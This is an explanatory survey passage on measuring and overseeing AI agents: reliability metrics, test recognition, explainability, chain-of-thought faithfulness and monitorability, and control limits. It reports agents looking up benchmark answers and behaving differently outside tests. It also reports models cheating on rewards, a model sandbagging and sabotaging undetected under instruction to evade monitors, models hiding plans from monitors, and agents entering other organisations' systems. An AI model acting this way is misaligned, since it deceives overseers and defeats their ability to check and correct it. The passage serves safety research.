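Researchers usually can't divide a real task into equal steps, so METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR runs an agent on many tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon measures human working time, and the agent may finish much faster or slower. METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

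The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that these curves could be explained simply if an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

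The model also predicts how short tasks must be for an agent to succeed more reliably. The task length for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life, which is 0.322 half-lives for 80% and 0.0145 for 99%. When Ord wrote, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a half-life, or 50% horizon, of 59 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for that agent. METR had estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

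The model fit people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so at a constant failure rate they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks. They actually completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that the data might combine skilled and less skilled people.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant half-life. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

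This matters most for short tasks that have to succeed almost every time. The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

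METR uses a third curve, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The existing data don't show which curve is right, so Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". An owner who needs 99% reliability can't calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon and has to measure it on many short tasks.

The original half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits estimates for a later AI model even less well. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. A constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes, and a k of 0.6 would have given 2 hours 12 minutes. Horizons this long are hard to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, estimated how long the others would take, and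 described the resulting confidence intervals as still very wide.

### What a horizon curve cannot reveal

A falling curve of this kind can arise even if an agent does not become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Across tasks of different lengths, its success rate would fall by 25% over the first hour, by 17% over the second and by less than 1% over the tenth. The failure rate appears to drop, although it is constant within each task, because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind.

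*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this ambiguity affects all the usual horizon curves, however precisely researchers measure them. Even a failure rate that rises during a task can produce a curve that seems to show it falling. Repeating each task provides some of the missing information, because two runs of one task share its difficulty. In METR's data, all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. Agents therefore tend to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, which helps an owner who can find out beforehand which tasks are which.

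Requiring an agent to succeed every time still considerably shortens the tasks it can handle. Zhao reports another group's estimate that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four runs is about 2.3 times shorter than the equivalent length for a single run. It would be four times shorter if runs were independent and every task had the same constant failure rate.

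Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In each task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received a starting number and two lists. It had to multiply the number by the first entry of one list, add the first entry of the other, and then repeat this with the result and the next entries. Some tasks had 24 steps, and others had 48, beginning with the same 24 as a short task. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but in 573 of 800 long ones. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was more than 31 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

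Most of the drop in the first model, and about half in the second, came from the longer lists in the prompt. For these models, compounding the error rate measured on short tasks would therefore underestimate failures on longer ones. Zhao used small models and an artificial task, and larger models may show a smaller drop. But the experiment shows why engineers should test an agent on tasks as long as those it will be given.

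### Twelve measures of reliability

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Suppose two agents each complete an average of 60 out of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 60, so its owner can learn to give it only those. The second has a 60% chance of completing each task, so its owner can't predict which attempts will fail.

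Rabanser and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, measured this difference in a study they presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and combining information. In tau-bench, the agent acts as a customer service representative who changes bookings and pays refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

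They ran every task five times under the same conditions and calculated twelve measures:

- **Consistency** has four measures: whether the runs have the same result, whether they use the same kinds of action, whether they use them in the same order, and whether they cost about the same.
- **Robustness** has three, which show how well the agent copes with faults in its tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
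- **Predictability** also has three, all based on how confident the agent says it is after each task.
- **Safety** has two: how often the agent breaks the rules of its job, and how severe the violations are.

In the robustness tests, tools failed with a probability of 20%, fields in the data were renamed, and GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations. GPT-4o also judged whether the agents had broken rules, for example by refunding too much or not checking a customer's identity.

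The formula for consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of one task that succeed. The score is 1 if p is 1, 0.64 if p is 0.9, and only 0.04 if p is 0.6. An agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in 60% of runs on every task scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its owner knows what will happen.

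Five runs give only a rough estimate of p. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can never split evenly. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, the first version of the formula had a worse problem because it gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it before publication.

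The tracker lists scores for all 15 agents. The table gives averages for the four most accurate and the four least accurate.

| Measure (1 is best) | Four least accurate | Four most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks completed | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Same result in every run | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Same order of actions | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unaffected by reworded instructions | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Confidence matches average success | 0.49 | 0.85 |
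| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 0.82 | 0.97 |

More accurate agents are much better at estimating their overall success rate and at following rules, but only somewhat more consistent. The least accurate agent completed 17% of tasks but had the fifth-highest score for giving the same result each time, because it usually failed.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, despite clear gains in rule-keeping and calibration. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench, where agents choose from a fixed list of functions, and barely at all on GAIA, where they can search the whole web. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a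 task in more ways.

Calibration alone does little to help someone decide whether to trust a particular result. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell which results to check. How well confidence separates successes from failures can be measured as the probability that a successful task received a higher confidence rating than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recent models improved on this measure on tau-bench but not on GAIA.

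Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with failing tools and renamed fields, yet some did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Raj and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which agents that tolerated rewording broke down when the task's surroundings changed. Their changes went further than Rabanser's, and in one the agent had to retrieve the description of a software fault from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes covered only a small part of what can happen in real use, so the high scores for coping with change may not hold outside the test.

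They also say that two sets of tasks represent few of the jobs that agents do, and that another harness might produce different results. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and the language model that judged safety can be wrong. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use, where a higher setting sometimes gives better answers. Companies have released more capable models since May 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but in late November the tracker still listed only the original 15 agents.

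Reliability may also be improving fast enough, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. In *New Paper*, an article about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that agents would become perfectly reliable in three years if the trend in their results continued linearly. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They accept in principle that consistency stops mattering once an agent almost never fails, but think that an agent working alone in a high-stakes job would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%.

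An owner needs more consistency from an agent that acts on its own results than from one whose results a person checks first. A traveller may be glad to get a different list of connections each time if the trip agent only suggests them. But if the agent also pays, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures means that one trip in ten goes wrong without warning.

### Random and systematic errors

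An agent that fails differently each time calls for other remedies than one that makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by dividing a model's total error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence". Incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely random.

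If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the two agents that complete 60% of tasks both have an average error of 0.4. The first agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, so its variance and incoherence are both 0. The second agent averages 0.6 on every task, which gives a squared bias of 0.4² = 0.16 and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Its incoherence is 0.24/0.4, or 60%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about how an AI should behave, and the team usually collected at least 30 answers to each. The share of errors that was random was larger when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

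Longer reasoning might go with more incoherence only because models reason for longer about harder questions. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. This comparison removes differences between questions, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors, because a model may also reason for longer in runs where it has already become confused.

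Greater ability did not reliably make models' errors less random. As the Qwen3 models became larger, their errors on easy questions became less random. Their errors on the hardest questions stayed as random or became more so, though this trend was noisy. However, incoherence measures the share of error that is random, so it can rise while random errors become rarer. If a model's total error falls from 20% to 5% and the random share grows from 40% to 80%, random error halves from 8% to 4%.

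Averaging several answers can reduce random errors. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. This method works for questions but rarely for actions. A traveller can ask the agent for five recommendations and take the most common one, but letting it buy five tickets would mean paying for all five.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may more often resemble industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks whose stated objective is also what people want. The boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points reliably made the same mistake because its reward favoured that behaviour. The researchers expect this kind of error to dominate if designers reward the wrong thing and models become more capable. Their experiments used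 models from 2025, so they don't measure how errors have changed in later ones.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Tests can miss behaviour that is rare but still harmful enough to matter. Suppose the trip agent makes no forbidden payments in 3,000 test runs. As with conventional software, its owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs will include one. If customers use the agent ten million times, that still allows for up to 10,000 forbidden payments.

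In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each request would lead to bad behaviour, and concentrated on the highest values. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved, so its result can be the same for a request that leads to bad behaviour once in a million answers and one that never does. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so they could extend the trend to far more requests than they had tested.

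For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a forbidden payment, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, a million requests will probably include one with a chance of about 1%. The owner can therefore foresee the risk at that scale even though no test has produced a forbidden payment.

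Jones and colleagues successfully forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Their method weakens the rule that a test must be about as long as the period it covers. But testers must name the behaviour in advance, and the method relies on later requests resembling the tested ones, so it can't account for a new kind of request, such as one from a criminal using a trick that no tester tried.

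### Agents that can recognise a test

Every measurement in this section also assumes that agents behave in tests as they do in real use, but an agent may have enough information to tell that it is being tested. The Princeton researchers examined their own harness and found that the names of folders given to the agent included "gaia-benchmark". In many cases, agents had looked up the answers on websites with copies of the test. A file that the agent could access also contained the correct answer to the task. The researchers removed the answer and the name, and blocked the websites, before publishing their final results.

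These leaks distort the results. An agent that looks up the answer in every run appears both accurate and consistent, but neither score predicts how it will do on a task whose answer nobody has published. The leaks don't prove that agents behaved differently because they recognised the test, since an agent searching for an answer might find a copy by accident.

An agent's ability to recognize tests is a bigger problem when testing for bad conduct, because more testing doesn't solve it. If an agent breaks rules only when nothing suggests a test, a million test runs without a violation are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This can happen without the agent intending it. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs and the version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversation both did well on the usual tests but behaved differently outside them.

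Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by copying real requests and websites. They can also run the same task with and without an obvious sign of a test, such as a revealing folder name, and compare the results. A difference would show that the agent responds to that sign. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the agent may respond to something the testers haven't noticed, such as an inbox with only three e-mails or a customer who never makes a spelling mistake.

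## Explaining what an agent did (2023 onward)

Even an owner who tests an agent thoroughly will sometimes have to work out why it did something unwanted. MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, could help explain its own behavior. It advised doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics by applying hundreds of rules from medical experts. When MYCIN asked for information, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was using.

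### What MYCIN could and couldn't explain

In a sample session in Scott, Clancey and colleagues' *Methods for Generating Explanations*, the user types WHY in response to a question from MYCIN about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. MYCIN displays its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and three facts it has already established, such as that the organism is rod-shaped. It then shows that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, rule 37 gives "strongly suggestive evidence" for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displays the next goal, which is to determine the organism's identity. The user can also ask HOW MYCIN established a fact, and in one case the answer is "You said so", with the number of the question.

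These answers were true because MYCIN recorded its goals and rules as it ran and translated that record into explanations. The translation was simple because the rules used only 60 basic expressions, each with an English template.

William Clancey then tried to use the rules to teach medical students. As he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the rules left out the reasons behind them. For example, one rule forbids prescribing tetracycline to children under 8, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not include that reason, so a student who knew only the rule could not judge whether a dangerous infection might justify breaking it.

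MYCIN also couldn't justify the order of its questions. It tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true explanation could be that rule 535 comes before rule 543.

Doctors often couldn't justify the rules they followed either. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that in the 1970s he and his colleagues had regarded such a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he considered it a rationale supplied afterwards, which helps people interpret and improve a rule but doesn't prove it correct.

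MYCIN could therefore accurately show how it had reached a conclusion, but not why its rules were good ones. A trained network can't produce even the first kind of explanation, because it has no rules to translate.

### Models that people can read

One response is to build a simpler model that imitates the network's results and present it as an explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because a simpler model that matched the network on every input would make the network unnecessary.

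An imitation can also match a program's results while using different information. US courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that uses race can reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

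Rudin prefers to train models that people can read directly. One such model has three rules about age and the number of past crimes, and it predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If people filling in the COMPAS survey get 1% of the factors wrong, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find false assumptions and errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

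Her evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can interpret any railway's website, so the trip agent still needs its language model. Her advice does apply to the software around the model. A rule that blocks payments above 400 euros is easy to read, and when the harness blocks a payment, it can report that rule as the reason, much as MYCIN reported its rules.

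### How much a short explanation must leave out

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy generalizes Rudin's objection, concluding that for some decisions of advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a bank's neural network decides on loans using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and all the network's weights is accurate but useless to the applicant. An explanation that names the two most important facts is easy to understand, but it leaves out the other 98, without which the network might have decided differently.

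He supports this with a result about data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every N-digit string its own shorter description. A string that encodes a model and its data may therefore have no shorter description that preserves everything.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states a similar limit in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. Any explanation with lower complexity than the model must differ from the model on at least one input. If it gave the same result for every input, it would compute the same function and so have the same complexity.

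This proof doesn't show that the error is large or that it affects an input that matters. A simpler program could match the bank's network for every applicant the bank will ever have and differ only on an impossible input, such as an age of 900. A network can also be much less complex than its number of weights suggests, because many weights may be redundant.

People rarely ask for an account of the whole model. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant, "With an income of 36,000 euros instead of 30,000, the model would have approved the loan." A clerk can check this by running the model once with the higher income. The explanation is short and completely accurate, although nobody could reconstruct the model from it. It leaves out most of the calculation because the applicant asked only what would have changed the decision.

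Clancey had reached a similar view with MYCIN. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down to the chemical bonds between the drug and the bone, but most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug stains children's teeth. How much to include depends on what the listener already knows and what they want the answer for. Yampolskiy's example of an ideal explanation is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player who wants to know whether the move is good doesn't need to know how the program found it.

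A short, true answer can still mislead. If a different postcode would also have reversed the bank's decision, a bank that mentions only income leaves out what a regulator would most want to know. Some questions may have no short answer. A forced win can be too long for any person to follow, and being sure that the network never discriminates by postcode requires accounting for all possible applicants. Yampolskiy's limit is a serious obstacle to answering such questions, but people can still get true answers to many narrower ones.

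### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent may take a hundred steps, using web pages, other programs and sometimes other agents, before it fails. The harness can record every action and reply, so people can see exactly what happened, but they still have to work out which step caused the failure.

Suppose three agents arrange the trip. At step 3, the first agent records the deadline as Wednesday instead of Tuesday. At step 8, the second compares trains without noticing the mistake, and at step 12 the third buys a ticket for Wednesday. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming later steps are adjusted to match. In this example, the decisive error is the wrong deadline at step 3. An owner deciding where to add a safety check might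 care more about step 12, the last chance to prevent the purchase.

The Ariane 5 investigators could confirm their explanation by reproducing the failure in a simulation. This is harder with agents, because two runs from the same point can differ. If someone corrects one step and the next run succeeds, it might have succeeded without the correction, so only repeated runs can show whether the correction helped.

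Zhang and colleagues collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts label the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The 184 labels took the experts 84 hours, or nearly half an hour each, and they were unsure about 15–30% of them. The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o using three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake.

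Reading the whole log worked best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step worked best for finding the decisive step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the decisive step.

The methods were more useful for rougher questions. In the logs of one carefully designed system, the best method picked a step within five steps of the decisive error in 43% of cases. All three methods also correctly identified the agent most often to blame in that system, so a designer could use any of them to decide which agent to improve first.

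The reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not reliably do better than GPT-4o. All these models are now old, so the figures don't show how well current models would do. Researchers have also developed new methods, such as RAFFLES (2025), which *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites.

Someone who finds the decisive step still has to explain why the model took it. The log often contains a possible explanation in the chain of thought the model wrote just before that step.

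### Whether the written reasoning is the real reason

A chain of thought resembles MYCIN's record because the model writes it before acting, and it can influence the action. But it may omit some of what influenced the action, and the action may not have depended on it at all.

In 2023, researchers began to test systematically whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues found that models could pick an answer because of a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so in those cases the answer did not depend on the written steps.

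Another common test is to ask a model a question with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is C". If the model chooses C much more often with the hint, the hint influenced it, and a complete explanation should mention this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of reasoning models by Chen and colleagues, along with the two earlier studies, as evidence that a model's reasoning can omit real influences, justify a decision after the fact, and fail to mention that the model exploited a flaw in its reward.

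The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether train A arrives before train B, and yes again when asked whether B arrives before A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model leaned towards "yes" for a reason it did not write down. Reasoning models did better on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

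### Schoolbook addition and the actual computation

These tests compare a model's words with its behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared its words with its internal computation. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in 2024, with a method called circuit tracing:

1. They trained a replacement for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or numbers ending in 5.
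2. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced each other and the answer.
3. They suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check whether the answer changed as the trace predicted.

For example, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

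The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but it learned to add through a separate process. The method in its reply is a valid way to check that 95 is correct, but it isn't how the model calculated the answer. The reply would also be a poor guide to when the model might make mistakes, because it describes carrying a digit, which the network never does.

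Circuit tracing is still far from giving the trip agent's owner a MYCIN-style answer. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces showed only a small part of the computation. A trace also covers an answer of only about one word, whereas an agent may write thousands of words during a task.

### Why imperfect reasoning is still useful

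A chain of thought can be useful without being a complete explanation. A monitor, which is a person or program that reads it to detect bad intentions, needs only enough information to notice that something is wrong. Researchers use the term "monitorability" to describe whether a chain of thought provides this information. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports research in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because they omitted key factors from their reasoning.

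About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) for monitoring the reasoning that models write down. They said this can work partly because models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some models that cheated wrote "Let's hack" beforehand.

Models also write out their reasoning because hard tasks require it. When a standard language model computes its next word, information passes through its layers only from first to last. A late layer's result can reach the early layers only through the text the model writes. A long series of reasoning steps doesn't fit into one pass, so the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory. Because it learned from human writing, people can usually understand what it writes there.

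This makes monitoring most useful against harm that requires a lot of planning, such as a complicated cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes the same point and warns that monitoring won't catch harm that a model can cause without complex reasoning. The trip agent could delete a file in one step without writing anything suspicious. Even on hard tasks, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

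Korbak and colleagues also warned that developers could easily lose this advantage. Reinforcement learning that rewards only results does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in readable English. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to produce harmless-looking reasoning even when it goes on to misbehave. Training the final answers to look good can have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. New kinds of networks might be able to reason without writing it down.

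### The evidence from 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 tests of monitorability in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* and found that most leading reasoning models could be monitored fairly easily, though not perfectly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

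These results mostly show how well Astra can hide its intentions when asked, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the monitors depend on a model's reasoning, a model that reveals less of it may receive fewer flags for the same conduct.

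In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, gave three reasons for the decline. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing anything down. This last change weakens the argument that hard tasks force models to reason in writing, because fewer tasks are hard enough to require it. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing", but he hoped researchers could improve it.

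The design of a network can also make an agent's reasoning harder to read. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, reports that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth". The network passes information through the same block of layers several times before it produces a word, so it can take more reasoning steps without writing them out. Studies have found that this method can match the same performance with 50–90% less computing power, which gives other companies a strong reason to copy it. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about later models that might use the method more heavily.

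Losing readable reasoning would also make accidents harder to investigate. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Anwar and colleagues offer evidence that developers can reverse some of the decline. Their method rewards a model when its reasoning makes its own answer easier to predict. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought and an answer after each. The training program compares each answer's probability after its own chain with its average probability across all the chains. Suppose the trip agent buys a bus ticket. If this purchase has a probability of 80% after the chain that led to it and 40% on average, the reward is ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69, before an adjustment for the answer's length. If both probabilities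 are 40%, the reward is zero.

A model could also earn this reward by developing a private code, such as writing "nice weather" whenever it is about to buy a bus ticket. To discourage this, the method penalises changes to the answers that follow a given chain of thought.

The researchers tested the repair on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model to write more, without the repair, brought the detection rate to only 3.9%, so longer reasoning explains little of the gain.

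They also tested a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to keep its reasoning short. Another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on two criteria from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025): whether a person can follow it, and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Shortening the reasoning had lowered its average score on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

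The method still left more than 60% of the cheating undetected in the programming experiment. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write reasoning that looks open while keeping the ability to hide its plans. Their results do show that the readability of a model's reasoning depends partly on what developers reward, and that developers can recover some of it without losing most of the efficiency gained from shorter reasoning.

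## Steering, stopping and confining agents (2023 onward)

A person who finds a bad plan in an agent's reasoning still has to stop or redirect the agent before it acts. Researchers studied this problem decades before language-model agents existed. Their results help explain what went wrong in 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems.

### The limit on every controller

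In 1956 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described a limit he called the law of requisite variety. In his model, a disturbance to a system and the response a controller chooses together determine the outcome. Suppose there are 8 possible disturbances and the controller has 2 responses, and that different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes.

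The controller has to use one of its two responses for at least 4 of the 8 disturbances, and those 4 lead to 4 different outcomes. It can therefore narrow the 8 disturbances to 4 outcomes at best. In general, the number of outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To guarantee a single outcome here, the controller would need 8 responses.

A traveller who can only approve or reject the trip agent's proposals can't turn a booking for the wrong city into one for the right city. But if the traveller rejects a booking before the agent pays, the outcome is no ticket, whatever was wrong with the booking. Rejecting therefore doesn't fit Ashby's assumption, and one response can deal with any number of disturbances. This is why people can often stop an agent that they couldn't steer. Stopping works only while a safe state is available, and it still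 leaves a traveller who wanted to arrive by Tuesday without a ticket.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that anyone in control needs: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; subsystems whose goals fit the overall one; and requisite variety. The paper's notion of variety includes how often a controller can intervene. A supervisor who can check one action a minute has little control over an agent that takes one every second, because 59 out of 60 actions go unchecked.

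### The work that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual situations, so taking over is the hardest part of the job. It is also the part operators practice least, because the machine does all the ordinary work.

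An operator who takes over must first find out what state the process is in, often under time pressure. Bainbridge added that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. She concluded that the operators of the most reliable automatic systems might need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene.

The same applies to people who supervise agents. A programmer who has let an agent write all the code for a year may have to repair it when the agent can't, without having read most of it. Better agents make this worse in one respect, because a traveller who has approved 200 correct bookings will probably read the next one less carefully.

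### When an agent has a reason to accept the off switch

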